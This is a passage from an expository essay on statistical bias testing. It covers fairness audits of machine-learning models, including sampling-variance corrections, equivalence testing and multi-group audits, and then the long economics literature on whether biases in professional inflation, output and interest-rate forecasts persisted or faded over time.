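In one simulation, a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups is zero, but the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The groups' measured accuracies therefore have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest would typically be around 28 points.

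Lum and colleagues correct for sampling variance by subtracting an estimate of it. Their confidence intervals need a second correction because they come from repeatedly resampling the data, which adds more noise. Over 1,000 simulated datasets with equal groups, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance with no correction or with only the first. With both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

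They then tested a model that predicts income from US census data. Without the corrections, its true positive rate appeared to differ significantly between age groups and between racial groups, but with them the intervals for these differences included zero. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The corrected result removes the evidence for a gap, but with groups this small it can't show that the rates are equal.

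Chance in training also affects the result of a bias test. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 101 models on random resamples of the same data and compared their decisions about the same people. One dataset was COMPAS, which is widely used in research on predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The models were almost evenly split on nearly a quarter of the people in its test data, so the decisions about those people depended on which model happened to be used. Error rates by group also varied widely between models.

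The researchers then combined the models by majority vote and withheld a decision when agreement was too low. They report that most common benchmarks are close to fair once they account for this variation. On COMPAS, the combined models' gap in false positive rates between White and non-White defendants was 1.8 to 3.0 points, much smaller than many published gaps.

The voting itself was not what made the COMPAS gap small, since single models already had an average gap of 2.1 points. Its effect on other data was mixed:

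| Gap in false negative rate | Single models, average | Vote, more decisions withheld | Vote, fewer decisions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income data, women and men | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| New York mortgage data, Hispanic and non-Hispanic applicants | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

The largest improvement, on the income data, came partly from leaving out difficult cases. The models would have been wrong about almost 40% of the people for whom they gave no decision, and an employer or a bank would still have to decide about those people. The study is stronger evidence against judging a training method by a few models than for voting as a solution.

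Variation between training runs doesn't excuse a gap between groups in a model already in use. If a hospital uses one fixed model, its patients are subject to that model's errors, whatever the average over other models that training might have produced. A pass also applies only to the model tested. A retrained version may not pass, and if a developer trains many models and releases one that passes, that model may have passed by chance.

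### Requiring evidence that a bias is small

In a conventional test, a system passes unless the data show a bias, so a lack of data favours the developer. Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the developer. The auditor or regulator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable gap between groups, and the system passes only if the data show that the true gap is smaller. Drug regulators have long used this method to check that two versions of a medicine have equivalent effects.

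Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply equivalence testing to insurance premiums. Their null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. They use two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The system passes if it does and fails if the interval lies entirely outside the margin. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass.

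Suppose the margin is 5 points and the model from the first example has a true error rate of 10% in both groups. With 1,000 and 50 people, the 90% interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so it can't fit within the margin. The verdict would be "insufficient information" even though the model is fair by this measure. For the model to pass 80% of the time, the test would need about 450 people in the smaller group. If the true gap were 2 points, still within the margin, it would need about 1,900.

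With a margin of 0.1, the veterans' readmission model would pass the earlier comparison of Black and White patients on the ratio of observed to expected events, because even the 95% interval lies within ±0.08. With the same margin for AUROC, the earlier comparison of women and men in the veterans' mortality model would almost certainly be inconclusive.

Equivalence tests also handle large samples better. With enough data, a conventional test will flag even a gap of a tenth of a point, while an equivalence test will pass it with greater confidence.

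An auditor who wants to accuse a company of unfairness must show that the gap is larger than the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) provides one test for this purpose and more sensitive ones for early warnings. With large samples, the first test leads to a false accusation 5% of the time when the gap equals the tolerance, and almost never when the gap is well below it. With the settings used in the paper's simulations, the most sensitive test raises an alarm about 13% of the time when the gap equals the tolerance, but it misses fewer real violations.

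The same data can therefore lead to three different statements. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 points with a standard error of 3 points, and the acceptable limit is 5 points.

| Claim to establish | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | 95% interval excludes 0 | −2.9 to 8.9: not established |
| The gap is above 5 points | One-sided 95% lower bound is above 5 | −1.9: not established |
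| The gap is within 5 points | 90% interval lies within ±5 | −1.9 to 7.9: not established |

A company could truthfully report the first two results as "no bias found" and "no violation found". The third result shows that the data are also insufficient to call the system fair.

These methods still depend on a correct standard error. Huang and Hooker tested whether rating variables in the premiums of 34 Illinois car insurers acted as proxies for race. They regressed prices on the variables with and without race, and checked whether the variables' coefficients changed. The usual formula for the standard error treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices, and so overstates the uncertainty. The researchers flagged none of the insurers with this formula and 16 with a corrected one.

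### Auditing many groups

Requiring equivalence in every group protects against false passes without correction for multiple testing, because a single failure blocks the system. But fair systems will rarely pass. If a fair system has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent groups, it will pass in all of them only about 1% of the time. The samples must therefore be much larger than for a single comparison.

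For auditors looking for violations, Tang and colleagues combine their stricter test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They prove that, in large samples, the combination controls the share of flags that are false if the groups don't overlap and the benchmark is known in advance. An audit of women, people over 60, and women over 60 doesn't meet the first condition because those groups overlap.

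Another approach is to choose the test cases more carefully. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) describe an auditor who can question a model without seeing how it works. The auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next cases, and estimates the largest difference between any two groups in the share of favourable decisions. They prove upper and lower limits on the number of questions needed, and extend the method to cases where the model's owner falsifies some of the answers to hide a disparity.

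Choosing questions carefully can reduce the work of comparing decisions, because a model will produce a decision for any case the auditor submits. Comparing error rates also requires the true outcomes, which come only from real cases. Better questions would not have increased the number of women in the veterans' test data who died after surgery.

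## Did biases found in economic forecasts persist?

Most of the biases that economists found in US forecasts of inflation and output did not last, but a bias in interest-rate forecasts persisted for decades. Even a precise estimate of bias describes only the period it comes from. Economists can check whether a bias continued after that period because surveys have recorded professional forecasts every quarter since 1968 and the outcomes are public.

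### Rational expectations and the early tests

The debate grew out of the theory of rational expectations, which economists were testing widely by the early 1980s. According to the theory, people make good use of the information they have. Their forecast errors should therefore average zero, and nothing known at the time of the forecast should predict them.

Economists tested the inflation forecasts in two surveys for bias, and both sets seemed to fail, as Croushore (2008) recounts in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*. The Livingston Survey, which began in 1946, asks a wide range of economists, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, asks people for whom forecasting is a major part of their job. Perhaps the most convincing result came from Douglas Pearce, who found in 1979 that a simple statistical model using only past inflation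 would have predicted consumer prices better than the Livingston economists did.

The surveys got a poor reputation, and many researchers ignored them when studying people's expectations. Critics also concluded that anyone could improve the forecasts by adding the average past error to each new one.

In *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1987), Roy Webb argued that forecasts may be impossible to improve even if they fail the Mincer-Zarnowitz test. Croushore lists Webb's reasons: statistical offices revise their data, the regression coefficients change over time, and forecasters may sensibly allow for a rare event that then doesn't happen in the years studied.

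### What longer samples showed

Croushore repeated the tests with forecasts made from 1971 to 2006, using inflation in the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. The mean error was −0.007 percentage points in the professional survey (p = 0.98) and −0.014 in the Livingston Survey (p = 0.96), so both passed easily.

The earlier failures depended on when researchers ran their tests. A test on the professional survey's forecasts from 1971 onward found significant bias only if the sample ended between the third quarter of 1979 and the end of 1980. In the 1970s inflation had risen much more than forecasters expected, and economists had this record when they began to test rational expectations. The early data were also poor. Until late 1970 the professional survey recorded its deflator forecasts only to the nearest whole number, and the journalist who ran the Livingston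 Survey sometimes altered forecasts when new data came out.

*Forecast Bias in Two Dimensions* (Croushore, 2012) compares the published studies of the professional survey's inflation forecasts and finds the same pattern. Su and Su found bias in forecasts from 1968 to 1973, and Zarnowitz found it at every horizon in forecasts from 1968 to 1979. Hafer and Hein found bias for 1970 to 1974, but not for 1970 to 1984 as a whole. Two later studies, covering 1968 to 1991 and 1969 to 2002, also found no bias.

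Pearce found that a model had an advantage over the Livingston Survey, but the same kind of model had none in Croushore's data, even in the 1970s. With the deflator figures available at each date, the model had a root-mean-squared error of 2.35 points from 1971 to 1981, against 2.17 for the survey. Over the whole period to 2006, the figures were 1.51 and 1.39. Neither difference was significant, and Pearce had studied consumer prices rather than the deflator.

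The professional forecasters were biased in some periods, even though their inflation forecasts pass the test for bias over the full sample. They pass partly because forecasts that were too low in the 1970s offset later ones that were too high. Tests on five years of forecasts at a time show bias in the late 1980s and for most of the 1990s. In the 1990s the forecasts were too high by 0.7 percentage points on average, when inflation averaged only 2.2%.

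These biases lasted for years, so Croushore tested whether they could be corrected by estimating the average error from the data available at each date and adding it to the next forecast. The table shows the root-mean-squared errors in percentage points.

| Survey and forecast dates | Original forecasts | Corrected by all past errors | Corrected by the last 10 years | Corrected by the last 5 years |
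|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, 1978–2006 | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| Livingston, 1983–2006 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

Every correction made the forecasts less accurate in this sample, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Correcting only after a significant test result did less harm but still didn't improve accuracy. Under that rule, the professional survey's error was 1.12 with ten-year windows and 1.18 with five-year windows. A bias had often nearly disappeared by the time it could be detected, so correcting for it then pushed the forecasts in the wrong direction.

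### A test in real time

In a similar, earlier dispute in finance, researchers had found that simple measures, such as the ratio of share prices to dividends, could predict stock market returns. But they fitted their regressions to the whole historical record, so each "prediction" used data from later years. In 2007 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested how well the same regressions would have worked for an investor who had only the data available at the time, and found that most of the predictability disappeared.

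Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested the known biases in economic forecasts in the same way. For professional forecasts, mainly those made three quarters ahead, they used the Survey of Professional Forecasters for output, prices and employment, and the Blue Chip survey for interest rates. For household forecasts, they used the Michigan survey and the newer Survey of Consumer Expectations.

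Their method imitates a forecaster who learns of a bias and tries to remove it. The forecaster uses the first 40 quarters to estimate how errors depend on something already known, corrects the next forecast accordingly, adds the new data when they arrive, and estimates again. Eva and Winkler then compare the two sets of forecasts over all the later quarters:

change = (squared errors of original − squared errors of corrected) / squared errors of original.

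A value of 0.10 means correction reduced the total squared error by 10%, and a negative value means it made the forecasts worse. To judge which gains could be due to chance, the researchers simulated 10,000 datasets in which the errors were unpredictable.

One of the best-known biases is in how forecasters revise their forecasts. If they react too little to news, the outcome will tend to be even higher than the new forecast when they raise it. Moving each forecast further in the direction of its latest revision corrects for this. Croushore's simpler method corrects for the average past error, or mean bias. The table gives the change in squared error from each correction, first fitted to the whole sample with hindsight and then applied in real time.

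| Forecast | Revisions, hindsight | Revisions, real time | Mean bias, hindsight | Mean bias, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.003 | −0.251 | −0.001 | −0.029 |
| Real GDP growth | −0.005 | −0.119 | 0.006 | −0.040 |
| Inflation, GDP deflator | 0.034 | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.416 |
| Inflation, consumer prices | 0.027 | 0.015 | −0.008 | −0.073 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.219 | 0.203 | 0.121 | 0.061 |
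| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.025 | −0.001 | 0.323 | 0.295 |
| Baa corporate bond yield | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.439 | 0.402 |

(The hindsight figures can be negative because the score leaves out the first 40 quarters.)

Correcting the forecasts using revisions would have made them worse for nine of the 12 variables other than interest rates, and correcting them using the mean error would have made them worse for 11. The largest loss from correcting mean bias would have been for inflation in the deflator, the measure on which forecasters had been found biased in the 1970s, where squared errors would have been 42% higher.

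The revision rule failed in the COVID-19 recession. In 2020 forecasters cut their predictions for GDP growth, and the rule cut them further because forecasters had usually reacted too little in the past. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied. For consumer price inflation, by contrast, the rule would have made forecasts worse between 2007 and 2020 and improved them mostly in 2021 and 2022, when forecasters underestimated a sharp rise. The overall gain of 1.5% is statistically significant, but Eva and Winkler regard the relationship as unstable.

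### Biases that lasted

Biases in interest-rate forecasts, by contrast, persisted. Using the latest forecast revisions to correct forecasts of the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank steers, would have reduced squared errors by 20%, and the gains built up through almost the whole sample. Correcting for mean bias improved forecasts of all eight interest rates and yields. The largest gain was 40%, for Baa corporate bonds. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 29%, which matches the result for ten-year Treasury yields.) Rates had been falling for decades, and forecasters kept overestimating them.

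Mean bias did not persist in every forecast related to interest rates. Eva and Winkler also studied forecasts of three spreads, such as the difference between ten-year and two-year Treasury yields, and correcting for mean bias made all three forecasts worse. When forecasts of two yields share a bias, it can cancel in the forecast of the difference between them.

Another lasting bias appears in individual forecasts but cancels out in their average. Forecasters who were above the survey average last time tend to be too high this time, and those who were below it tend to be too low. Using this pattern in real time improved the forecasts of all 23 variables, by 1% to 21%. The gain for consumer price inflation was only about 3%, but it grew steadily, and the estimated relationship hardly changed.

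The household surveys show that even a long-lasting bias can end. From around 1990, the average inflation forecast in the Michigan survey stayed above actual inflation for two decades, and correcting for this would have consistently improved accuracy. After 2020, inflation rose far above what households expected, and the same correction made the forecasts less accurate. Over the full Michigan sample, correcting in real time still reduced squared errors by 3%, compared with 24% for a correction made in hindsight. In the newer household survey, which began in 2013, a correction made in hindsight would have reduced squared errors by 25%, but correcting in real time would have raised them by 10%.

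### When the outcome data change

Even the existence of a bias can depend on which version of the outcome a researcher uses. In the 2025 version of *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore studied professional forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP in the current quarter. Statistical offices revise these figures for years, so the same forecasts can be compared with several different outcomes. These are the results for forecasts made from 1971 to 2023:

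| Outcome data | Mean error, percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First release with profits and GDP, usually about three months after the quarter | 0.046 | 0.157 |
| First annual revision | 0.203 | below 0.001 |
| Last release before a major revision of methods | 0.197 | below 0.001 |
| Data as of January 2025 | 1.211 | below 0.001 |

The forecasts pass on the first line and fail on the other three. Measured against the latest data, the bias is large for a share that ranged from about 4% to 12%, but it isn't clear that the forecasters were at fault. Some revisions change what the statistics measure. In 2013, for example, the US began to count intellectual property products in GDP, which forecasters in 1971 could not have anticipated.

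Croushore then tried to correct the forecasts in real time. When the correction used the most recent data at each date, with five-year windows, it raised the root-mean-squared error against the first release by 39%. When it used only first releases, the increase was about 5%. Much of the 39% is probably due to measuring the bias against heavily revised data but testing the corrected forecasts against data with almost no revisions. The 5% figure is a better guide to how much accuracy a careful forecaster would have lost.

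Applying only half the estimated bias reduced the damage, as did correcting forecasts only when a test designed for unstable biases rejected the hypothesis of no bias. With both refinements, the corrected forecasts were about as accurate as the originals when judged against first releases of the data. Correction helped significantly only when the goal was to predict the latest version of the data, in which case it reduced the root-mean-squared error by 7% with ten-year windows.

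In a 2026 version of the paper, Croushore tested forecasts of inflation over the next year. They passed the full-sample test against all six releases of the outcome data but failed in shorter windows, because opposite biases had again offset each other over the full sample. The best correction reduced the root-mean-squared error by 6%, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. These results favour correction somewhat more than those for profits, but they still don't establish that it works.

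### Can a real bias fail an out-of-sample test?

Out-of-sample tests may miss real biases. In 2004 the econometricians Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued that this lack of power, rather than false in-sample findings, often explains why in-sample and out-of-sample tests disagree. An in-sample test uses every observation to estimate the bias, while an out-of-sample test must reserve some for the first estimate and judge the corrections on the rest. They concluded that in-sample results are usually more credible.

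If errors are independent, with a constant bias of 0.3 standard deviations, an in-sample test on 160 quarters of data will almost always detect the bias, because the full-sample estimate will typically be 3.8 standard errors from zero. Real-time correction that uses the first 40 quarters only as a starting window will reduce squared errors by about 7% on average. That gain is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so an ordinary comparison of corrected and uncorrected errors will miss it more often than not, even though the bias never changes. Eva and Winkler's simulated thresholds allow for the noise in estimating a correction, which should lessen this problem.

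The noise also means that correcting a small bias can be a mistake. If the bias is b, the errors have variance σ², and the correction uses the average of n past errors, then the expected squared errors are

without correction: σ² + b²

with correction: σ² + σ²/n.

Correction helps on average only if the bias is larger than its standard error (b² > σ²/n). An unbiased forecaster who corrects anyway, using 40 independent errors, increases the expected squared error by 2.5%.

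Forecasts three quarters ahead share many of the same shocks, so 40 quarterly errors may be worth only about ten independent ones. Noise in the estimated bias could then raise the squared errors of corrected forecasts by about 10% at first, and by less as the record grew. Correcting the deflator forecasts raised squared errors by 42%, far more than noise alone normally would if the process had stayed the same, so either the bias or the typical size of the errors must have changed after the early years.

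Eva and Winkler accept that in-sample tests have more power when the underlying relationship is stable and the researcher has the right model. They doubt that economists can often be confident of either, and they think unstable biases explain most of their results better than low power does. The two sides are partly answering different questions. An in-sample test can show that forecasts were biased in the past, which is enough to reject a theory about those years. For someone using the next forecast, it matters more whether the bias is still there.

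### Forecast errors that a machine could predict

Professional forecasts may still leave room for improvement even when simple corrections are rejected. In *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022) trained a machine-learning system on hundreds of economic and financial series, using only data available before each survey's deadline. Its inputs also included survey forecasts. The system reselected its predictors each quarter and also selected how many years of past data to use.

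In out-of-sample tests from 1995 to 2018, the model's mean squared error was 15% lower than the median professional forecaster's for inflation a year ahead, and 12% lower for GDP growth. It was 38% lower than the median household's for inflation. In the last five years, the model's advantage over the professionals on inflation was 37%. The main weakness it revealed in the survey forecasts was that people gave too much weight to their own judgement and too little to public information.

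This is good evidence that some forecast errors are predictable in real time, but it doesn't show that a fixed bias persisted. The forecasts swung between optimism and pessimism, and the information that helped to predict errors changed from quarter to quarter. Bianchi and colleagues agree with Eva and Winkler that past revisions stop being useful for predicting errors out of sample. The machine also failed to predict the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 and made errors about as large as the professionals'.

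The researchers chose the system's settings by how well it predicted the most recent quarters. When they used ordinary cross-validation instead, its forecasts were poor. That method divides the data at random, so later quarters help to predict earlier ones. Many AI developers also divide their data at random when they hold out cases for testing.

This research defines bias as the difference between a person's forecast and a machine's, so researchers can calculate it before the outcome is known. The website *Bias Tracker* publishes updated estimates for the median professional forecaster, now using a neural network as the benchmark. This measure is only as accurate as the benchmark, whereas the other tests use the average error against actual outcomes.

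In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study, Fisher, Melosi and Rast found persistent and predictable errors in professional forecasts of long-run inflation, as reported in Central Banking's *Professional long-run inflation forecasts are flawed*. This is evidence that forecast biases do not always disappear soon.

### Forecasters who passed

Most of these studies started with biases that earlier tests had flagged, whereas the usual question for AI systems is what happens after a pass. This difference matters even if the bias never changes. Suppose the true bias is constant at one standard error, and a test flags it when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The estimate will average about 2.5 standard errors when the test flags the bias and about 0.7 when the test passes it. If the test is repeated on new data of the same size, the new estimate will average 1.0 in both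 cases, so flagged biases will seem to shrink and passed ones will seem to grow.

The fact that flagged biases faded is therefore no reason to expect a system that passes a bias check to stay unbiased. It does suggest that the size of a bias in one period can be a poor guide to its size in the next, which makes a finding of little bias less reliable, as well as a finding of large bias.

In Croushore's 2008 study, a survey of professional inflation forecasts passes the zero-mean-error test for 1971 to the third quarter of 1985, but fails it from that quarter to the end of 2006. An economist who tested the survey in the mid-1980s, once the outcomes were in, would have found no bias with this test just before two decades of forecasts that were too high on average. This is one series from one country, but it shows that passing a bias test does not guarantee passing it later.

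The earlier test also missed errors that offset each other, because forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high in the early 1980s. *Are 'unbiased' forecasts really unbiased?* finds a similar problem in the Federal Reserve's forecasts, where opposite errors in different economic conditions can cancel out, as they did in the Bank of Korea's. A test that allowed for this showed that the Fed's forecasts were biased.

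The comparison with AI has limits. Professional forecasters see their errors and can change their methods, whereas a frozen model keeps making the same predictions from the same inputs. Its bias may last longer if the conditions in which it is used stay the same. Economic surveys also provide only one outcome per quarter, while a hospital model may produce thousands of predictions in that time. The larger number makes the estimate of the model's bias in that quarter more precise, but it can't show whether the bias will be the same a year later.

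The same uncertainty applies when a developer finds and removes a bias. If a model's risk estimates are two points too high on average during testing, subtracting two points corrects the average for that period. If the uncorrected estimates later become one point too low, the corrected ones will be three points too low.

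## Why do forecasters' biases change over time?

Biases in economic forecasts change mainly because the economy changes and forecasters need time to catch up. Economists call a lasting change in the process behind the data a structural break. If average inflation rises from 2% to 4% and forecasters don't notice at once, they will make a run of errors in the same direction. According to Croushore, forecasters usually do well for a while, then their forecasts get worse, and they respond to their errors by improving their models.

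### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster predicts one quarter ahead and has had an average error of zero for years. The average outcome then jumps by 2 points. The forecaster takes eight quarters to adapt, so the average error is +2 during those quarters and zero afterwards. Someone else tries to improve the forecasts by adding the average of the last 20 errors to each new forecast.

In the first quarter after the jump, none of those 20 errors reflects it, so the correction is zero. In the second quarter one of them does, and the correction is 2/20 = 0.1. It grows by 0.1 each quarter and reaches 0.7 in the eighth. After k biased quarters the remaining bias is 2 − 0.1k, so the correction reduces the squared error by

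2² − (2 − 0.1k)² = 0.4k − 0.01k².

Adding this up for k from 0 to 7 gives a saving of 9.8 units.

From the ninth quarter the original forecasts are right on average, but all eight biased errors are still among the last 20 errors. The correction therefore adds 0.8 to every forecast for 13 quarters, which increases the total squared error by 13 × 0.8² = 8.32. The old errors then drop out one by one, and the correction shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1 over another seven quarters, adding a further 1.4. The total increase is 9.72, almost as much as the correction had earlier removed.

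These figures leave out the noise in the estimated bias, which adds σ²/20 to the expected squared error in every quarter, or 1.4σ² over the 28 quarters, if the forecaster's ordinary errors are independent with variance σ². With a standard deviation of 1, half the size of the jump, the tiny gain of 0.08 becomes a loss of 1.32. The result depends heavily on how long the forecaster takes to adapt:

| Quarters of bias | Saved during the bias | Cost afterwards | Net, before noise | Net, after noise |
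|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 2.86 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 8 | 9.80 | 9.72 | 0.08 | −1.32 |
| 12 | 21.34 | 18.02 | 3.32 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 51.30 | 28.70 | 22.60 | 20.60 |
| 40 | 131.30 | 28.70 | 102.60 | 99.60 |

Here, correcting a bias helps only if the bias lasts at least 11 quarters. This would explain why real-time correction worked for interest rates, which forecasters overestimated for decades, but mostly failed for output and inflation. A frozen AI model can't adapt, so it may belong near the bottom of the table.

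A shorter window reacts faster. If the correction uses the last five errors instead of 20, it removes 23.2 units of error during the eight biased quarters and adds 8.8 afterwards, a net gain of 14.4. But noise then adds 0.2 units every quarter, which cancels the gain after 72 quarters. The shorter window therefore reduces total error only if such episodes occur more often than once every 18 years. A 40-quarter window increases total error by 0.38 units even before noise.

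### Why shifts in the average matter most

A change in an average is especially harmful to economic forecasts. An article on the Economics Observatory website calls this a location shift and describes it as the basic cause of forecast failure, in which outcomes are much further from the forecasts than the usual margin of error. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied the problem for decades. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), they assume that every forecasting model is wrong in ways its users don't know about, and look for ways to limit the systematic failures that follow location shifts.

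A simple model shows why averages matter more than other features. Suppose that each quarter's inflation closes half of the gap between the last quarter's inflation and the long-run average:

inflation = average + 0.5 × (last inflation − average) + noise.

If average inflation rises by 2 points and the forecaster keeps using the old average, every forecast is too low by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. Now suppose the average stays the same, but the share of inflation's gap from average that carries over to the next quarter rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the forecaster still uses 0.5. The forecasts are then too low when inflation was last above average and too high when it was below. These errors make the forecasts less accurate, but they cancel over time and leave no bias. A model that leaves out an important variable can also be right on average, because its constant absorbs the variable's usual effect,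 but it becomes biased when the variable's average changes. A similar shift occurs when a classifier is used at a new hospital where the disease is more common.

One defence is to forecast that inflation will stay where it was last quarter. After the same 2-point rise, this forecast is too low by 1 point in the first quarter, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third, so the bias soon disappears even if nobody notices the break. While nothing changes, however, its mean squared error is one third higher than the correct model's. Clements and Hendry (1996) found a similar trade-off. Models of changes can outperform models that pull forecasts back towards a long-run relationship, and adjusting the constant in the second kind of model can reduce the bias but may increase the variance of the errors. No such method can help with a shift that comes after the forecast is made.

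### Finding biases that cancel out

The biases in the professional survey's inflation forecasts offset each other over the full sample, and the Livingston Survey shows the same pattern. *Are Inflation Expectations Rational?* (Andolfatto, Hendry and Moran, 2005) reproduces results from a 1999 study by Thomas, who applied the Mincer-Zarnowitz test to the Livingston inflation forecasts. The forecasts failed the test for 1960 to mid-1980 (p < 0.001) and for mid-1980 to 1997 (p = 0.009), but passed for the period as a whole (p = 0.32).

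Splitting the sample in this way requires the researcher to choose a date, and trying many dates leads to false alarms. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*, designed a test that avoids this choice. It calculates a statistic for the forecasts in a window of fixed length, such as 60 quarters, then moves the window forward one quarter at a time and recalculates until it reaches the end of the sample. The forecasts fail if the largest statistic exceeds a critical value.

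The critical value has to be higher than usual because testing many windows gives more chances of a large statistic by chance alone. For a single test of whether the mean error is zero, the statistic is the squared ratio of the mean to its standard error, and the 5% critical value is 3.84. For the largest statistic over all windows, the simulated critical value is 11.83 if each window covers a tenth of the sample. It falls to 5.47 if each window covers nine tenths, because such windows overlap almost completely and are barely separate tests.

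If the eight biased quarters in the earlier example are part of an 80-quarter sample, and the ordinary errors again have a standard deviation of 1, the mean error over the full sample is 0.2. This gives a statistic of about 2.4, so the forecasts pass. A window that covers exactly the eight biased quarters has a mean error of 2 and a statistic of about 32, far above the critical value of 11.83. (In practice, eight quarters would be too few for the test's theory to hold.) With a window of 16 quarters, half of them unbiased, the statistic is only about 8. This is below the critical value of 10.56 for that length, so the test would probably miss the bias. Rossi and Sekhposyan therefore recommend checking the results with more than one window length.

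The rolling test also has less power than an ordinary one when a bias is constant, because each window uses only part of the data. Rossi and Sekhposyan measured this on simulated series with about 100 forecasts and windows of 60. When they added half the standard deviation of the noise to every outcome, the ordinary test detected the bias in 55% of samples and the rolling test in 36%. In another simulation, the added term was a full standard deviation and changed sign about halfway through the forecasts. The ordinary test then found a bias in only 0.3% of samples, fewer than if there had been none, because the opposite errors increased the measured variance without moving the mean. The rolling test did better but still found the bias in only 19%.

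The contrast was much sharper in real data. Rossi and Sekhposyan applied the joint test of intercept and slope to inflation forecasts up to 2008 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and from the Greenbook, which the Federal Reserve's staff prepares before policy meetings. Over the full sample, the statistic never exceeded 1.82 for either set of forecasts at any horizon, compared with an ordinary critical value of 5.99. The largest rolling statistics ranged from 27 to 158, compared with critical values of roughly 11 to 13. Underestimates in the 1970s, when oil prices rose repeatedly, had again offset overestimates in the 1980s, when the Federal Reserve brought inflation down. Blue Chip forecasts failed even the ordinary test, probably because their record began in 1980 and so had no errors from the 1970s to offset the later ones.

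Because inflation is persistent, some of these rejections may be false alarms, but the margins are so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of them. Using the same method, the researchers also found that the Federal Reserve's informational advantage over private forecasters weakened after 2003.

### A well-known pattern that faded

The relationship between forecasters' errors and their forecast revisions also changed. In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko reported that professional forecasters reacted too little to news about inflation. They regarded this as a stable fact about forecasters, whom they considered rational but limited in the information they had.

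In a 2025 working paper, Roman Frydman and Morten Tabor tested whether the pattern was stable by regressing the errors of the Survey of Professional Forecasters on its forecast revisions. Tabor summarizes the paper in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* From 1970 to 1979 the slope was 1.117 (p = 0.069), so a forecast raised by 1 point was still about 1.1 points too low relative to an unrevised one. From 1980 to 2019 the slope was 0.072 (p = 0.604). It became significantly positive again in 2020 and 2021, but that period has only eight observations.

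These estimates differ widely, but the one for the 1970s is imprecise. The difference between the slopes is 1.045, with a standard error of 0.61 if the two periods are independent. That gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the slope changed. Frydman and Tabor also used an algorithm to search the whole sample for breaks. It found several, and the slope was significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974. Searching so many possible dates can produce false breaks, but other studies also suggest that the slope is unstable. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, found this instability for individual forecasters too.

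Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, estimated a slope of 1.010 for inflation from 1970 to early 2019 and 0.111 from 1983 on. For output growth, the slope fell much less, from 0.717 to 0.507. When they estimated the slopes over ten-year windows, the values rose and fell widely, and forecasters seemed to react too little to news in some decades but not in others.

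### Four explanations

Economists disagree about why these biases appear and disappear. In Andolfatto and colleagues' model, the central bank changes its inflation target about once every ten years without telling anyone. People see only its interest-rate decisions, which also respond to temporary events, so they need time to work out that the target has changed. After a cut in the target, they expect too much inflation for several quarters, even though they make good use of the information they have.

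The researchers simulated 1,000 histories of 80 quarters each and applied the usual test to the four-quarter forecasts. The test rejected rational expectations 38% of the time, even though the model assumes them. When the researchers let people in the model see the target, the rate was still 34%. Most of the rejections therefore came from short samples of persistent data, and hidden changes of target added little. The simulation is stronger evidence against the test than it is evidence that hidden changes of target explain forecasters' bias.

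Hajdini and Kurmann assume instead that forecasters know everything that can be known. In their model, the economy switches between regimes, and forecasters know the current regime and how likely a switch is. Suppose that inflation averages 2% in one regime and 6% in the other, with a 10% chance of a switch each quarter. In the low-inflation regime, the best forecast is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4%. This forecast is 0.4 points too high in every quarter without a switch and 3.6 points too low when a switch happens, and these errors average zero over a long enough period.

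In a sample without a switch, the best forecast has a bias of −0.4, while a forecaster who ignores the other regime and always says 2% has none. A bias test on such a sample favours the worse forecaster. Across both regimes, the mean squared error without noise is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44 for the best forecast and 0.1 × 4² = 1.6 for the other. Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican peso of the early 1970s. Traders priced in a devaluation for years and seemed to be wrong, until the peso lost almost half its value in 1976.

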